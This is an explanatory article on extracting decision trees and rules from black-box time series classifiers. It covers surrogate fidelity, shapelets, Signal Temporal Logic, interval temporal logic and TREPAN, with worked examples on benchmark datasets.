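# Extracting Rules and Class Descriptions from Black-Box Time Series Classifiers, and Why They Do Not Explain Single Predictions

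## What does it mean to extract rules from a time series classifier?

A time series is a list of measurements in a fixed order, such as the electrical signal of one heartbeat sampled 96 times. A time series classifier is a model that assigns such a list one of several labels, such as "normal" or "infarction" for a heartbeat. Many of these classifiers are neural networks with so many internal numbers that nobody can follow how they arrive at a label. Rule extraction attempts to describe such a trained model in statements a person can read, for instance "if the signal drops steeply early in the beat, the model returns 'infarction'". A doctor or an engineer can use these statements to check what a model responds to before relying on it.

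### Series, labels and the benchmark archives

A recording of a whale's call is a series with one channel, because each point holds a single number. A motion tracker that follows a hand produces three channels, one for each coordinate. Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023) use both examples in *Bake off redux* and add that the points need not be ordered by time. The outline of a shape in an image, read point by point, is also a series. To build a classifier, a developer collects series with known labels and fits the model to some of them (the training set). The developer then measures the model's accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, on others (the test set).

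Most research draws its series from two public archives. Eamonn Keogh's group at the University of California, Riverside released the UCR archive in 2002 with 16 datasets, and Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) expanded it to 128 in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, all with one channel. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018) introduced the University of East Anglia's multichannel counterpart with 30 datasets. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) expanded that archive to 133 datasets, under the name Multiverse, in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*.

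Five small or medium UCR datasets recur in work on explanation. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) uses all five to present a method for describing what a classifier does on each class.

| Dataset | What each series records | Classes | Series | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | One heartbeat | Normal; myocardial infarction (heart attack) | 200 | 96 |
| GunPoint | Position of an actor's hand in each video frame | Aiming a replica gun; pointing without one | 200 | 150 |
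| Coffee | Spectrum of a coffee sample | Arabica; Robusta | 56 | 286 |
| FordA | Engine noise | Fault symptoms present; absent | 4,921 | 500 |
| FordB | Engine noise, noisier conditions | Fault symptoms present; absent | 4,446 | 500 |

Mekonnen and colleagues list 48 series for Coffee, but the archive has 28 for training and 28 for testing, according to *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023). Two of the five datasets, Coffee and GunPoint, are very easy. Dau and colleagues count them among twelve "solved" datasets, meaning that at least one algorithm labels every test series correctly. A clean set of rules for a Coffee classifier is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on a harder problem.

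### Why deep classifiers are black boxes

Explanation papers most often test the fully convolutional network (FCN), which Wang, Yan and Oates (2016) proposed as a baseline in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*. Its basic operation is the convolution. A filter, which is a short list of weights, slides along the series, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 is easy to read because the sum is the value two steps ahead minus the present one, so it is large wherever the series climbs.

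The difficulty comes from combining many filters. The FCN has 128 filters in its first layer, 256 in its second and 128 in its third. Each second-layer filter works on the outputs of all 128 first-layer filters at five neighbouring positions, so it has 640 weights, and the third layer builds on the results. Between layers, the network rescales the numbers and sets the negative ones to zero. It then averages each of the last 128 outputs over time and converts the averages into a probability for each class. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024) gives the total as 264,704 adjustable numbers, excluding the final layer.

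*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes black boxes as systems that hide their internal logic from the user. An FCN fits this description even when the user can inspect all of its weights, because reading them does not show why the model gave a heartbeat its label. Many extraction methods do not use the weights. They submit series to the model and record its outputs, so they work on any classifier.

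*LSTM Fully Convolutional Networks for Time Series Classification* (Karim, Majumdar and colleagues, 2017) introduces the LSTM-FCN, which runs a second branch alongside the FCN and joins the two just before the final layer. The second branch is a long short-term memory network, which carries a memory from one step of its input to the next. Karim and colleagues give it the whole series as a single step, because performance fell considerably when they fed in the points one by one. The branch therefore doesn't follow the signal through time, although even a correct diagram of the architecture can suggest that it does.

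Neither the FCN nor the LSTM-FCN is a leading classifier any more. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) reports a mean accuracy over the UCR archive of 0.788 for the FCN and 0.830 for LITE, which has under 4% as many parameters. In the *Bake off redux* comparison, Middlehurst and colleagues found that two methods of other types, MultiROCKET+Hydra and HIVE-COTEv2, were significantly better than the rest. Researchers still use the FCN and LSTM-FCN to test explanation methods because they are convenient. Mekonnen and colleagues trained both on 100 random splits of each dataset. The FCN averaged 1.00 on Coffee, 0.99 on GunPoint, 0.90 on FordA, 0.88 on FordB and 0.87 on ECG200, and the LSTM-FCN was within 0.02 of it on each.

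### Decision trees, and why a series is harder than a table

A decision tree classifies a case with a sequence of tests. In a table of patients, the first test (the root) might be whether age exceeds 60. Patients over 60 then go to a test of blood pressure and the others to a different test, and every path ends in a leaf that carries a label. Joining the tests along one path with "and" gives an if-then rule, such as "if age is over 60 and systolic pressure is over 140, then high risk." A tree with five leaves gives five rules. Guidotti and colleagues name trees, rules and linear models as the few kinds of model that researchers generally accept as readable.

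Those tests make sense because a column means the same thing in every row. Heartbeats can also go into a table, with columns from "value at point 1" to "value at point 96", and we can fit a tree to it. The tree might produce the rule "if the value at point 57 exceeds 0.8, then infarction". RDocumentation's *ecg200* notes that the unit of time in this dataset is unknown, so we can't say where point 57 falls in seconds. The 0.8 isn't a voltage either, because the series in the older UCR datasets are rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. It means 0.8 standard deviations above this beat's own average. Dau and colleagues defend the rescaling with the example of GunPoint, where a classifier that used the raw height of the hand would go wrong if the camera zoomed or an actor wore high heels. Their reasoning is sound, but rescaling makes the individual values even less meaningful on their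 own.

Neighbouring values in a time series also depend on each other, unlike those in an ordinary table, as Middlehurst and colleagues note in the Multiverse paper. This complicates experiments on the model. To test whether a stretch of a series matters, a researcher changes it and runs the classifier again, but a careless change produces a series that could never occur. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Local Explanation Methods for Time Series Classification Models*, use a country's electricity consumption as an example. If random noise replaces part of the record, the result no longer makes sense as consumption data, and the model's response to it is hard to interpret.

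The same pattern can also occur earlier or later, or take longer, in one recording than in another. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a GunPoint series of the pointing class could pass for one of the gun class if the recording had started a little later. Another UCR dataset records the power demand of two freezers in one house. How long the compressor runs varies a good deal and is unrelated to the class. The freezers can be told apart by how quickly demand falls after the compressor switches on. A test at a fixed time point would miss that difference whenever the compressor switched on earlier or later.

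Archive data partly hide this problem. Critics cited by Dau and colleagues object that the archive is full of perfectly aligned patterns of equal length, whereas a natural walking cycle varies by at least 10% in duration. Rules with fixed times probably look better on such data than on raw recordings. For these reasons, researchers usually base the tests in a tree or rule on shapes and their timing, using event primitives (a rise or a peak, recorded with a few numbers), shapelets (short, distinctive stretches of a series) or formulas of temporal logic.

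### Surrogates and fidelity

A researcher can extract rules from a black box by running a collection of series through it, recording the labels it returns, and fitting a small decision tree to those labels instead of the true ones. The tree is a surrogate, a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one.

Suppose a surrogate tree for a heartbeat classifier has two tests. If the signal dips below −1 in the first 40 points, the tree returns "infarction". If it does not, but a steep rise begins after point 70, the tree also returns "infarction". Otherwise it returns "normal". Here are its labels on ten series, with I for infarction and N for normal.

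| Series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | I | I | I | I | I | N | I | N | I | N |
| Surrogate tree | I | I | I | I | I | N | N | N | I | N |
| True label | I | I | N | I | I | N | N | N | I | N |

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same label as the black box, whether or not that label is correct. The two differ only on series 7, so fidelity is 9/10, or 0.9. The tree labels series 7 correctly and the black box does not, so the tree is more accurate overall (nine correct against eight) but misrepresents the black box on that series. Its path for series 7, "no early dip, no late rise, therefore normal", justifies a label the black box never gave. On series 3 the tree repeats the black box's mistake, as a faithful surrogate should.

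Guidotti and colleagues define fidelity by treating the black box's output as the truth. Mekonnen and colleagues instead score their explanations by R², the share of the variation in the black box's output that a surrogate reproduces. An R² of 0.68 is not comparable with 68% of labels matching.

Some classifiers are trees or rule sets from the start. Their rules are the classifier itself, so there is no second model to compare them with and no fidelity to measure. Building such a classifier is a different task from explaining an already trained black box, even when the rules look identical.

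### One heartbeat, three statements

Take a single ECG200 recording that a trained FCN labels "infarction", and suppose that it contains an early dip. Someone looking at it might make any of these statements:

- Early dips are more common in infarction recordings than in normal ones.
- The FCN tends to return "infarction" for recordings with an early dip.
- The FCN returned "infarction" for this recording because of its early dip.

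They sound alike, and papers slide from one to another, but the evidence needed for each is different.

The statement about how common early dips are describes the classes in the data. Anyone can check it without a classifier, by counting early dips in the 133 normal and 67 infarction recordings.

A description of the model covers what the FCN tends to return for a class, and checking it requires running the FCN. It can be false even when the description of the data is true, because the network may pick up some other difference between the groups. The team that built a UCR dataset on whisky fraud worried about this. They wanted classifiers to detect the alcohol level from a spectrum taken through the bottle, so they made sure that no bottle appeared in both the training and test sets, which kept a model from scoring well by recognising bottles. The two descriptions also differ because the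 model makes mistakes. An FCN with an accuracy of 0.87 mislabels about one heartbeat in eight, and a description of the model has to account for those heartbeats too.

The "because" statement gives the reason for one prediction, and counting over other recordings cannot establish that reason. Testing it requires altering this recording, for example by filling in the dip, and running the FCN again. If the FCN still predicts "infarction", the dip was not necessary, and something else in the beat, perhaps a steep late rise, was enough without it. The tendency across the class could still be real.

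Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable if a person can follow its whole logic, and locally interpretable if a person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. A class description is a global explanation restricted to one label. An explanation of why one series got its label is local, or instance-level.

Researchers began moving from explanations of single predictions to claims about whole classes early on. Wang and colleagues used the class activation map, a technique first developed for images, to mark which stretches of a given series contributed to a label. From example maps, they then concluded that label 0 in CBF, a synthetic dataset, depends mostly on the region of a sharp drop, which is a claim about a whole class. The move from claims about the model to claims about the data is harder to notice. Mekonnen and colleagues compare their class summaries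 for Coffee with published spectroscopy and find that both emphasise strong peaks for Robusta, and valleys and weaker peaks for Arabica. The match suggests that the networks learned a real difference between the beans. It cannot confirm that the summaries describe the networks, because a summary that described only the coffee would match just as well. The R² scores are used to check whether the summaries describe the networks.

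A surrogate tree for ECG200 describes how the model treats a class, but a patient whose heartbeat was just classified as "infarction" has a question about one prediction. How much can we learn about the model from a class description, and what does that description not explain about the patient's heartbeat?

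## What can a rule about a time series say?

Rules extracted from a classifier can contain only the kinds of condition chosen beforehand. If no condition describes the order of two peaks, no rule can depend on that order, even if the classifier does. Four vocabularies for these conditions are common in work on time series: event primitives, shapelets, Signal Temporal Logic and interval temporal logic.

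They are easier to compare on an invented recording, in which a sensor reads an engine's temperature once a minute, in degrees above or below normal. The temperature climbs to a small peak at minute 2, dips below normal at minute 6 and reaches a larger peak at minute 9. The last row holds the same readings in reverse, so the larger peak comes first.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
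|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A classifier could easily treat these two series differently. Whether a rule can do the same depends on its vocabulary.

### Event primitives

*Learning Comprehensible Descriptions of Multivariate Time Series* (Kadous, 1999) proposes using event primitives, simple shapes such as rises and peaks, to get readable descriptions of recordings with several channels. *Classification of Multivariate Time Series and Structured Data Using Constructive Induction* (Kadous and Sammut, 2005) presents TClass, a classifier that uses these primitives. TClass learns from the true labels, so it is not a surrogate for a black box.

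Its general-purpose primitives are rises, falls, plateaus, local maxima and local minima. A peak has two parameters, time and height, so the recording's peaks become (2, 3) and (9, 4). A rise has four, which are its midpoint, average value, gradient and duration. The climb from minute 6 to minute 9 becomes (7.5, 1.25, 1.7, 3), where 1.7 degrees a minute is the slope of the best-fitting line. Start and end values could also describe the climb, but each depends on a single reading, so noise affects them more than an average or a fitted slope.

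These lists do not yet fit into a table, because one series may have two peaks and another seven. TClass therefore pools the peaks from all the training series, treats each as a point on a plane of time against height, and picks a few points as centres. Every peak belongs to the region of its nearest centre. Each region then supplies one column, which records whether a series has a peak there. Suppose the pooled engine recordings yield three centres:

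| Region | Centre (minute, height) | Peak in the recording | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | (3, 3) | (2, 3) | Yes |
| Late high peak | (9, 5) | (9, 4) | Yes |
| Late low peak | (8, 1) | None | No |

A column could also hold the number of peaks in the region. TClass uses the class labels to choose its centres. It tries random sets of centres and keeps the set whose regions have class mixes that differ most from the overall mix. Kadous and Sammut calculate that a thousand random tries have a better than 99.99% chance of including a set from the best 1%.

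Any ordinary tree learner, or a surrogate tree, can use the finished table. In Kadous and Sammut's teaching example, a company has recorded the volume of six support calls in 30-second segments. The resulting tree has one test, which classifies the customer as angry if a loud stretch starts around segment 10 and lasts about 3.3 segments. To clarify "around" and "about", Kadous and Sammut replace the centre with the range of the training events in its region, which gives a start between 9 and 12 and a duration of 3 to 4. They point out that the classifier doesn't apply this range to new calls. The printed range can be much narrower than what the tree accepts. If the training peaks in the engine's "late high" region had heights from 4 to 6, the rule would show that range, but the tree would also accept a peak of height 20 at minute 9, because no other centre is nearer.

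Kadous and Sammut tested TClass on 95 signs of Auslan, the Australian sign language, and on 500 heart recordings. One signer repeated each sign 27 times while wearing gloves that recorded 22 channels. Each heart recording had one of seven labels, which doctors had established by other means, such as surgery.

| Method | Error on signs | Error on heart recordings |
|---|---|---|
| TClass, one tree | 14.5% | 45.5% |
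| TClass, best result from voting | 2.1% | 28.0% |
| Averages over equal segments | 5.5% | 28.5% |
| Median cardiologist | – | 29.7% |

The accurate versions combine the votes of many classifiers. The centres are chosen at random, so each run produces different regions, and the classifiers' rules are not defined over the same ones. A single tree avoids that problem, but the one for signs had about 132 leaves. To get something readable, Kadous and Sammut trained a classifier to separate one sign from all the others. Its first rule for "thank" excludes any sign in which the right hand does not turn palm up early on, which removed about 92% of the training examples. The result agreed well with the dictionary's description of the sign. Kadous and Sammut summarise their classifiers as "either comprehensible or accurate". On the heart recordings, the segment averages, which use no events, did nearly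 as well as voting, so the main argument for event primitives is readability.

The three engine columns cannot distinguish the reversed recording from the original. The reversed recording has peaks at (2, 4) and (9, 3). The first is nearest to the "early" centre, and the second is slightly nearer to "late high" than to "late low", so both recordings get the row "yes, yes, no". More centres would separate them but would also add columns and make the tree longer.

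### Shapelets

With event primitives, someone must decide beforehand which shapes matter. Ye and Keogh (2009), in *Time Series Shapelets*, instead take the shapes from the data. A shapelet is a short stretch of a training series. Most series in one class contain a close match to it, and most series in the other class do not.

To measure how close a series comes to containing a shapelet, a program slides the shapelet along the series and computes a distance at every position. It keeps only the smallest:

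d(S, T) = the minimum over i of √[(tᵢ − s₀)² + (tᵢ₊₁ − s₁)² + …]

Here S is the shapelet, T is the series and i is the position where the comparison starts. For example, the shapelet (0, 3, 0) is a sharp peak from another engine recording. It can be placed at ten positions in the series. At minutes 1 to 3 the readings are 1, 3, 1, so they differ from the shapelet by 1, 0 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 2, which gives a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41. At minutes 8 to 10 the readings are 2, 4, 2 and the distance is 3. The other eight positions all give more than 3, so the smallest distance, d, is 1.41. A rule only needs to set a threshold on d, for instance "if the distance to (0, 3, 0) is below 2, then fault".

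Ye and Keogh choose the shapelet and the threshold together by information gain, which measures how much a split reduces the mixing of classes. The mixing in a group is its entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each class's share, so a group with only one class has entropy 0. In their example, six series from class A and four from class B have an entropy of 0.673. A threshold puts five A series on one side and the remaining five series, one A and four B, on the other. The two sides have entropies of 0 and 0.500, which average 0.250, so the gain is 0.423. The search considers stretches of every length from every training series. A dataset of 200 series with 275 points each has 7,480,200 candidates, although the search can discard most of them early.

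On GunPoint, the search produced a tree with one shapelet and a test accuracy of 93.3%. The shapelet is a small dip in the series recorded when the actor has no gun. The dip occurs because her hand swings slightly too far as it returns to her side, and she corrects it. With a gun, she feels for the holster and moves more carefully, so there is no dip. The main attraction of shapelets is that a person can check an explanation like this one against the video.

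However, the minimum distance records how well the shapelet matches at its best position, but not where that position is. Since (0, 3, 0) is the same in both directions, the reversed engine recording also has a distance of exactly 1.41, and no threshold on that distance can separate it from the original. A tree that uses two shapelets can require both patterns to be present, but it cannot require one to come first.

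*Random Dilated Shapelet Transform* (Guillaume, Vrain and Elloumi, 2021) notes that two series containing the same shapelet may differ in where it occurs, at what scale, or how many times. The method adds the position of the best match and the number of matches whose distance is below a threshold. This number depends on the distance measure. With raw values and a threshold of 2, the engine recording contains (0, 3, 0) once. Many methods first rescale each stretch to mean zero and standard deviation one. Both peaks (1, 3, 1 and 2, 4, 2) then match the shapelet perfectly because they have the same shape, and a threshold of 1 gives a count of two.

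The extra features help accuracy, but the resulting model is a large weighted sum rather than a small tree. By default, it uses 30,000 features, three from each of 10,000 random shapelets.

*Logical-Shapelets* (Mueen, Keogh and Young, 2011) shows that a rule can fail badly when its vocabulary cannot express the difference between two classes. A cricket umpire signals "no ball" by holding out one arm and "wide ball" by holding out both. Accelerometers on the wrists record the same sharp rise once for the first signal and twice for the second. A single shapelet can only test whether the rise occurs, and it classified 44.89% of the test signals correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Mueen and colleagues then allowed conditions that join shapelets with "and" or "or", and required the joined shapelets to match at places that do not overlap. Accuracy rose to 95.91%. On new signals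 recorded with a phone, it was 89.06%, against 48.43% for the single shapelet. The training set had only nine series, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

To explain how a single series was classified, shapelet methods usually draw the shapelet over the series where it matches best, a practice that *INSHAPE* (2026) seeks to improve on. The drawing shows where the match is, but the rule itself ignores position unless it includes a separate condition on it.

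### Signal Temporal Logic

Engineers who test aircraft and engines have long needed exact statements about timing, such as "after the switch closes, the voltage settles within two seconds". *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced Signal Temporal Logic (STL) for this purpose. Its simplest statements compare a signal with a number, as in x ≥ 2. If there are several channels, a statement can also compare a weighted sum of their values at one moment with a number. "Not", "and" and "or" combine statements, and three further operators specify when they must hold. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this syntax and uses it for classification. A series gets one label if it satisfies a learned formula and the other if it does not.

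Every formula also has a margin, a number that measures by how much a series satisfies or violates it. STL papers call it robustness. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) presents such a measure for a related logic, and *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) presents several variants. The usual version computes a formula's margin from the margins of its parts. In the table, φ and ψ are any two formulas, t is the time at which we evaluate them, and [a, b] is a time window counted from t.

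| Formula | Meaning | Margin at time t |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ c | The signal is at least c | x(t) − c |
| not φ | φ fails | Minus the margin of φ |
| φ and ψ | Both hold | The smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | At least one holds | The larger of the two margins |
| eventually[a, b] φ | φ holds at some point in the window | The largest margin of φ in the window |
| always[a, b] φ | φ holds throughout the window | The smallest margin of φ in the window |
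| φ until[a, b] ψ | ψ holds at some point t′ in the window, and φ holds from t to t′ | The largest value, over all t′, of the smaller of two numbers: the margin of ψ at t′, and the smallest margin of φ from t to t′ |

The score of an "always" statement is a minimum over time because the statement must hold at every moment, while the score of an "eventually" statement is a maximum because one moment is enough to make it true.

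Now take a rule for the engine: at some point in minutes 0 to 4 the temperature is at least 2 degrees, and five to seven minutes after that point it reaches at least 3.5. In symbols,

eventually[0, 4] (x ≥ 2 and eventually[5, 7] x ≥ 3.5).

To find its margin at minute 0, we evaluate the part in brackets at each minute from 0 to 4.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
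| Largest x − 3.5, five to seven minutes later | −3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smaller of the two | −3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −2 |

At minute 2, for example, the inner window covers minutes 7 to 9. The highest reading there is 4, which exceeds 3.5 by 0.5. The outer "eventually" takes the largest number in the bottom row, so the margin is 0.5. Because the margin is positive, the recording satisfies the rule. It would still satisfy the rule if each reading changed by less than 0.5, because a minimum or maximum cannot change by more than the largest change in its inputs. For the reversed recording, the same calculation gives −0.5. The formula therefore distinguishes the two recordings, which the shapelet and the three event columns could not do.

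"Until" is useful for conditions that must hold up to an event. "The temperature stays at or below 4 until it falls to −0.5 or lower, within eight minutes" is true of the recording because the temperature dips at minute 6. The dip goes 0.5 below its threshold and the earlier readings stay at least 1 below theirs, so the margin is again 0.5.

Operators can also nest and refer to different channels. One property from a later paper by Maler and Ničković requires that whenever a trigger signal rises, the absolute value of another signal drops below 1 within 600 time units and stays there for at least 300. This property combines an order, a deadline, a duration and a relation between two channels.

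For classification, only the sign of the margin has a fixed meaning. Li and colleagues caution that a small margin does not always mean the classifier is less certain. The margin's size depends on the units of measurement and on how the margins of other series are spread. When a formula mixes channels, taking the minimum may mean comparing degrees with amperes.

Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026) observe in *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* that STL describes limits on a signal's value much better than it describes shapes such as oscillations or overshoots. To describe a wave, an STL formula has to constrain the signal at many separate moments, so it fits one particular wave too closely. They propose an extended logic that can also refer to frequencies.

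Plain STL also cannot compare a signal's value at one moment with its value at a later one. "The second peak is higher than the first" is true of the engine recording, but a formula can only approximate it with fixed numbers, such as a first peak below 3.5 and a second above 3.5. Another engine with peaks of 5 and 6 would fail that test. *On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics* (2012) adds an operator that "freezes" the signal's value at one moment for later comparison. For some shapes, it is simpler to add the slope as an extra channel, so that "rising" becomes a threshold on that channel.

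### Interval temporal logic

STL evaluates its statements at single moments, but people often describe a recording in terms of intervals, such as a fever that lasted from Monday to Wednesday and a headache that began on Tuesday. *Interval Temporal Logic Decision Tree Learning* (Brunello, Sciavicco and Stan, 2019) bases its rules on HS, Halpern and Shoham's logic of such intervals.

An interval is a pair of time points, the first earlier than the second. Two different intervals can have one of twelve relations: adjacent to, later than, begins, ends, during, overlaps, and the inverses of these six. The engine recording contains all the relations in the table below.

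| First interval | Second interval | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 degree, minutes 1–3 | At most 0 degrees, minutes 4–7 | The first is before the second |
| Falling, minutes 5–6 | At most 0 degrees, minutes 4–7 | The first is during the second |
| Rising, minutes 6–9 | At least 1 degree, minutes 8–10 | The first overlaps the second |

An HS formula can express that some or every interval in a given relation to the current interval has a certain property. Brunello and colleagues illustrate the benefit of such relations with a few invented patients who all have a headache at some point. One class consists of the patients who had both fever and headache, but never at the same time. A tree that uses only whether each symptom occurred reaches 75% accuracy, while a tree with interval relations classifies every patient correctly. Both results are for the data used to build the trees, in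 an example designed to show the benefit.

*Knowledge Extraction with Interval Temporal Logic Decision Trees* (Sciavicco and Stan, 2020) extends the method to raw numbers. Each test in the tree has the form "there is an interval, in relation X to the current one, on which channel A is at most (or equal to, or above) the value a". The algorithm picks the combination of relation, channel and value with the highest information gain. A further setting relaxes the test so that only a share of the readings, say 80%, must meet the condition. Tests can also apply to the slope of a channel. The method takes a lot of computing time on long series, because the number of intervals rises from 66 for 12 readings to 11,175 for 150.

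Each series starts at the top of the tree with its first two time points as the current interval. If it passes a test, the interval that satisfied the test becomes the current one, and the next test refers to that. If it fails, the current interval stays the same. Two successive tests can therefore express a sequence, such as "a later interval at or below 0 degrees" followed by "a later interval at or above 2 degrees". The engine recording passes the first test with minutes 4–7 and the second with minutes 8–10. The reversed recording passes the first but fails the second, because only one reading after its cold spell exceeds 2 degrees, and an interval needs more than one reading.

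When several intervals satisfy a test, Sciavicco and Stan leave the choice between them to the implementation, and that choice can change the outcome. Suppose a branch tests first for "a later interval at or above 1 degree" and then for "a later interval at or below 0 degrees". If the program picks minutes 2–3 for the first test, the cold spell comes afterwards and the recording passes the second. If it picks minutes 8–10, no later interval remains and the recording fails. Someone who reads the branch as "a warm spell followed by a cold one" would expect the recording to pass in both cases.

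In Sciavicco and Stan's experiments, these trees were the most accurate method on three of nine multichannel datasets, including one tie. Methods that compare whole series by distance were best on five. The comparison is rough because most of the test sets had only 24 to 45 series, and the trees' results were the best of five runs with different settings. Still, the results suggest that trees using a readable vocabulary of intervals can compete on some problems. Like TClass, these trees are themselves classifiers.

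### What each vocabulary can express

| | Event primitives | Shapelets | STL | Interval temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Through clock times ("early", "late") | No | Yes, with exact gaps | Yes, usually without exact gaps |
| Duration | Yes, as a recorded number | Only the shapelet's own length | Yes, in time units | Mainly relative to other intervals |
| Repetition | Yes, if columns hold counts | Only with an added count or several joined shapelets | A fixed number of times | A fixed number of times |
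| Relations between channels | Events joined by "and" | Shapelets joined by "and" | Conditions at the same moment or a set time apart | Before, during, overlaps and the rest |
| Detailed shape | Slopes and heights | Yes | Poorly | Poorly, apart from slopes |

Most of the weak entries have a remedy, such as adding a column for "the first peak comes before the second", a position for each shapelet or a slope channel for STL. Each addition enlarges the vocabulary, which gives the search more candidates to try and the reader more kinds of condition to understand. The richer logics can also express sequences that nobody would naturally notice in a recording, so a more precise rule isn't necessarily more useful.

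The choice of vocabulary limits a surrogate's fidelity. Suppose a black box returns "fault" for the engine recording and "normal" for its reversal. A surrogate tree that uses only the three event columns receives the same row for both, so it must give them the same label and will disagree with the black box on one of them. Neither more training data nor a deeper tree can fix this.

Low fidelity would at least reveal that something is missing. The problem is harder to detect when the missing distinction usually coincides with one that the vocabulary contains. Suppose the black box responds to a second peak higher than the first, and in nearly all the available recordings such a peak is also above 3.5 degrees. A surrogate with the condition "late peak above 3.5" would then match the black box almost perfectly, and its rule would be easy to read. But on an engine with peaks of 6 and 5, the surrogate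 would return "fault" where the black box returns "normal", and a fidelity score computed on the original recordings would not reveal this.

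## How is a decision tree extracted from a trained classifier?

A surrogate tree learns from inputs that the black box has labelled. Each test divides these inputs between two branches, so after four even splits, a set of 400 leaves only 25 in each branch. Tests near the bottom of the tree therefore depend on few cases. A trained network can relieve this shortage by labelling new inputs, including invented ones. Craven and Shavlik (1996) based their algorithm TREPAN on this idea in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

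### Growing a tree with queries

Many earlier methods searched for rules one at a time and tested each against the network. This search can become very large, as Craven and Shavlik explain in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997). With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 3²⁰ possible rules, about 3.5 billion, because for each feature a rule can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore it. TREPAN instead learns a decision tree from examples supplied by the network, without looking at the network's weights.

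TREPAN starts with a single leaf and repeatedly replaces a leaf with a test. It picks the leaf where a new test could improve fidelity most, according to this score:

share of inputs that reach the leaf × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

If 40% of inputs reach a leaf with a fidelity of 0.9, its score is 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04. If 10% of inputs reach another leaf with a fidelity of 0.5, its score is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second leaf first.

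To choose the test, TREPAN uses the training examples that reach the leaf and generates more. It draws a random value for each feature, based on how often the values occur in the training data and within the conditions on the path. If the path requires an age over 60, every generated patient is over 60. The network then labels the generated examples. In the 1996 experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test, even when few of them were real.

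A test can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". For example, "at least two of early dip, late rise and high peak" replaces three pairs of conditions joined by "or". TREPAN stops splitting a branch once it is very likely that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same label. It also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

They tried TREPAN on four datasets, none of them time series. For comparison, they trained C4.5, a standard tree learner, on the true labels.

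| Dataset | Fidelity | Tests in the tree (average) | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 11.2 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four problems, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. Learning from the network therefore gave more accurate trees than learning from the true labels, at least on these problems, which Craven and Shavlik had chosen because networks did well on them.

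Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, ran TREPAN without the invented rows to check how much they contribute. Fidelity was clearly lower on three of six problems, about the same on two, and considerably higher on the sixth, the diagnosis of faults in telephone circuits. The features in that problem depend on one another in known ways that the invented rows did not reproduce well enough.

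Raw time series have the same problem in an extreme form, because 96 values drawn separately would look nothing like a heartbeat.

### A network that predicts the Dollar–Mark rate

*Understanding Time-Series Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1997) applies TREPAN to a network that another research group had trained to predict the next day's change in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The network's inputs were 69 daily indicators. Twelve summarised the history of the exchange rate itself, and the other 57 covered interest rates, stock indices, other currencies and similar data. TREPAN could invent rows here because people had already turned the series into a table of indicators. The conditions in the extracted tree are about these indicators, not about shapes in the series.

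In his thesis, Craven used TREPAN to reproduce only the direction of the predicted change, up or down, and not its size. The test set was the last 216 days of the data. He also trained two ordinary tree learners, C4.5 and ID2-of-3+, on the actual movements of the rate. Like TREPAN, ID2-of-3+ uses "at least m of n" tests.

| Method | Correct directions | Tests in the tree | Conditions in those tests |
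|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 61.6% | – | – |
| TREPAN | 60.6% | 5 | 14 |
| ID2-of-3+ | 59.3% | 78 | 303 |
| C4.5, using only the network's 20 inputs | 54.6% | 53 | 53 |
| Same direction as the day before | 52.8% | – | – |

The network started with 69 inputs, but training removed all but 20. With so few test days, none of the differences in accuracy is significant at the 5% level. TREPAN classified only three more test days correctly than ID2-of-3+, so its clearest advantage is the size of its tree.

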